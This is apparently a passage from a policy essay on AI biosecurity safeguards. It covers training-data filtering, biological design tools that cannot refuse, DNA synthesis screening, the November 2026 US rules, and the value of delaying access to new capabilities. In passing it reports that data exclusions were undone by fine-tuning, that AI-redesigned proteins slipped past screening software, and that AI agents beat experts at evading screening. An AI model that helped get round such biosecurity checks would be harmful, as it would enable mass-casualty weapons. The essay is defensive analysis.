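A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be built into the weights and withstand attempts to remove it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline hazardous requests but leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, where someone could recover it. Data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning that knowledge. Before training, the developer uses software to find documents on hazardous subjects, removes them, and trains on the rest.

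The strongest published result for language models is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood.

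Filtering did not stop those models from using hazardous information that someone gave them. This matters for AI agents, which can search the internet and read what they find. A filtered model would give less help to a novice who doesn't know what to look for, but a trained scientist who has the right papers could still use it to explain and combine them.

The models in the experiment were also very small by the standards of 2026. A larger model might infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it has learned, and developers can't remove ordinary biology without ruining the model for science. Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone who uses the model, including vaccine developers. A company could release a filtered model openly and keep an unfiltered one for vetted users, but it would have to train both. Filtering also doesn't affect the capable open models people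 have already downloaded.

Some researchers try to remove knowledge after training instead, which would be cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite a method that lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge while largely preserving its other abilities. A lower score does not prove the knowledge is gone, since the model may only have become worse at answering that kind of question.

### Models that cannot refuse

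The limits described so far mostly assume a model that people talk to. Biological design tools take in and produce sequences or structures. Evo 2, one of the most capable, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. For each new position in a sequence it estimates

P(next letter | all the letters before it)

for each of the four letters A, C, G and T. The software picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

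The user of a DNA model enters a sequence and has nowhere to state a purpose. The training data doesn't link sequences to the intentions of the people who want them, so the model has no basis for identifying a harmful request. It also can't output a refusal, because its output consists only of the four letters of DNA. Developers therefore can't use refusal training on such a model, and Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

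A company that runs a design tool on its own servers can put filters around it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists filters on the inputs and outputs of design tools among its priority measures. Filtering a design tool is harder than filtering a chatbot because it requires predicting what a sequence would do in a living thing, which biologists often cannot tell without an experiment. Language models that write sequences raise the same difficulty. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to the estimated risk of the proteins it designed.

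Filters cannot control many design tools, because anyone can download them. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The researchers found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how freely people could get it, so developers evidently were not deciding what to publish according to risk. Some firms now offer biological design through a website and keep the weights private, according to NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan spring 2026* (2026). This lets the firms watch for misuse, but outsiders know less about what the models can do.

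### The viruses designed with Evo

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from its training data. This approach resembles filtering text but has held up less well. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability through further training, although the resulting model was only modestly good at the task they tested. ESM3's developers also removed known hazardous proteins from that protein model's training data, but testers recovered such proteins in a large fraction of their attempts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose AI agents could help people undo these exclusions. If so, lack of skill would stop fewer attackers.

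Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute have also used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, starting from a small, well-known virus. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. *Science* published the study on August 6, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, which adds that the work could help develop new treatments. Doctors are interested in such viruses because they can kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

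This was the design of a whole working virus rather than a single part. But a later analysis found that the working genomes were closely related to known viruses, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked. To cause a pandemic, a virus also has to spread between people and overcome their immunity. A working genome does not provide either ability by default, and scientists have far less data on these abilities from which a model could learn.

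Some scientists want to control data partly because it is scarce. Steph Guerra, a biologist by training and lead author of RAND's August 2026 report, proposes tiered access, which would let only legitimate scientists obtain the datasets most relevant to misuse. She told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). She worries more about open data and tools from universities than about drug companies' data, which is already private.

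Data controls would make the exclusions more durable. Leaving a kind of data out of a model achieves little if anyone can download that data and train the model on it. The controls have to come before publication, since nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of laboratories have copied. They would also slow research, because biologists use open data to check and build on each other's work. The proposal is easiest to defend for a small amount of new data, such as measurements of how particular changes make a virus spread more easily, and hard to defend for genomes in general.

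### Screening DNA orders

A design can cause harm only once someone makes it, and most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. These companies can check orders regardless of which model the customer used, if any. The displacement objection is therefore much weaker here, provided that attackers cannot switch to another supplier.

DNA suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, their staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. ChinaTalk says that firms with about 80 per cent of the world's capacity already do this voluntarily. Gammack, an executive at one of these suppliers, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a rival that skips the checks may win the order.

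The share of suppliers that screen orders matters less than whether an attacker can find out which ones don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those would catch a particular order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28 per cent chance of success and a 72 per cent chance of alerting someone. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen is certain to succeed.

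### The screening study of 2025

Screening software has traditionally looked for resemblance to known threats. AI design tools weaken this approach because they can produce working proteins that look unlike anything in nature. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that the screening software that suppliers relied on did not reliably detect some AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern.

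The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be harmful. They told the software's makers about the weakness. The makers wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out, and detection improved substantially.

A small number of companies could fix the flaw in their screening software and pass the update to suppliers, which is impossible with an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. But Wittmann and colleagues expect that better design tools will require stronger screening, so the software will need further fixes. Chan and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which AI agents beat the median human expert at several computer tasks, including evading screening. AI progress makes limits on models more important, but it could also weaken the screening that is supposed to back them up.

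As a remedy, Chan and colleagues recommend judging a sequence by its likely function as well as its resemblance to a known threat. The 2024 US federal framework was due to adopt a standard based on function on October 13, 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted 11 days earlier that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply it.

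### The US rules of November 2026

The White House replaced that framework on November 5, 2026. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The 2024 framework had suppliers check sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

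The more important change is probably in enforcement. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will now set the standards and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

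The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, a new machine may run only jobs that verified software has authorised. The rule does not cover machines already in laboratories. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back these older machines or offer trade-ins.

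王 recounts that biosecurity experts who spoke to *Science* welcomed the policy but listed gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that no supplier sees everything a customer has bought elsewhere, and that privately funded buyers are exempt. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

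The exemption for private buyers is the most serious gap, because an attacker is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Congress could close the gap, and NTI wants it to merge two existing bills into one law that covers all suppliers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' support is better evidence that the burden is bearable, since they, unlike the AI companies, would have to do the screening.

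An American law would still leave foreign suppliers uncovered. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers and no national screening requirement, though some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily. Hopkins (2026) thinks, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, access to the American market could persuade foreign companies to adopt the same checks without a treaty. That should work only for suppliers who want American customers.

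### Controls on chemical precursors

Chemistry has older physical checks, such as inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates export licences for precursors and equipment that a weapons maker could use. Many of these controls apply at borders and to large quantities, so they work better against states and big purchasers than against someone who buys a small amount domestically.

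A chemical supplier has an advantage over a DNA supplier because it knows exactly what it is selling and doesn't have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. The quantity ordered also helps it assess risk, since mass harm with a chemical usually takes a lot of it, whereas a tiny sample of a pathogen may be enough because it multiplies. But the chemical supplier still has to judge why a customer wants a precursor, and a novel toxic molecule may need only ordinary ingredients that are on no list.

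*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* also recommends enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment. This may be the better use of effort for chemistry, where FAR.AI found weak limits on some leading models.

### What a few months of delay is worth

If open-weight models always trail by a few months, limits on closed models postpone an attacker's access to each new ability. The value of this depends on how fast the danger is growing. Suppose that the risk from the best unrestricted model doubles every d months, and that effective limits on all closed models leave attackers with open ones that are L months behind. At any given time, the limits then remove this share of the risk:

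1 − 2^(−L/d)

| Lag of open models | Risk doubles every 12 months | Risk doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 per cent lower | 50 per cent lower |
| 8 months | 37 per cent lower | 75 per cent lower |

Even a short lag is therefore valuable when models are improving quickly. The calculation is a best case for the limits, because it assumes that they hold perfectly and that every company has them. Even then, they only delay the same danger by four or eight months. A patient attacker can wait, and a project that takes a year in the laboratory loses little by starting with a slightly older model.

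The delay helps most if other people use it to prepare. Four months is probably too short for the new US rules, which come fully into force in October 2027. If a closed model were released in November 2026, an open-weight model four months behind it would appear around March 2027. With a lag of eight months it would appear in July, still ahead of the rules. Software can be fixed sooner, and a developer could give the makers of screening software early access to a restricted model, so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses before an equally capable model is free to download. Vaccine factories and better hospital preparation take years, so delaying one model by a few months hardly affects them.

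RAND's strategy centres on this preparation. Its nine measures are meant to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. Owens notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack that would fail is less tempting. In RAND (2026), an interview about the report, Guerra says no single intervention is "bulletproof" but the layers together create friction along the whole path to an attack. She also lists the use of AI to get round biosecurity controls as one of three main risks. Failures of the layers are therefore not independent, and multiplying their failure rates would make an attack look less likely than it is.

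The displacement objection is strongest against strict limits that one company adopts alone and keeps indefinitely. Once a free model gives the same help, a company that still refuses mostly blocks the scientists who prefer its product. The objection is weaker against limits on abilities that no open model yet has, such as the research skills for which Anthropic restricts Mythos 5. Those limits meaningfully delay access to the abilities, and scientists who lose access can apply for it.

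This delay ends as soon as any capable model is poorly protected, whether or not its weights are public. In biology, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the best closed models it tested, so the time open models take to catch up with them is a reasonable measure of the delay. In chemistry, an attacker may not have to wait for an open model, because a less protected closed model is already on sale.
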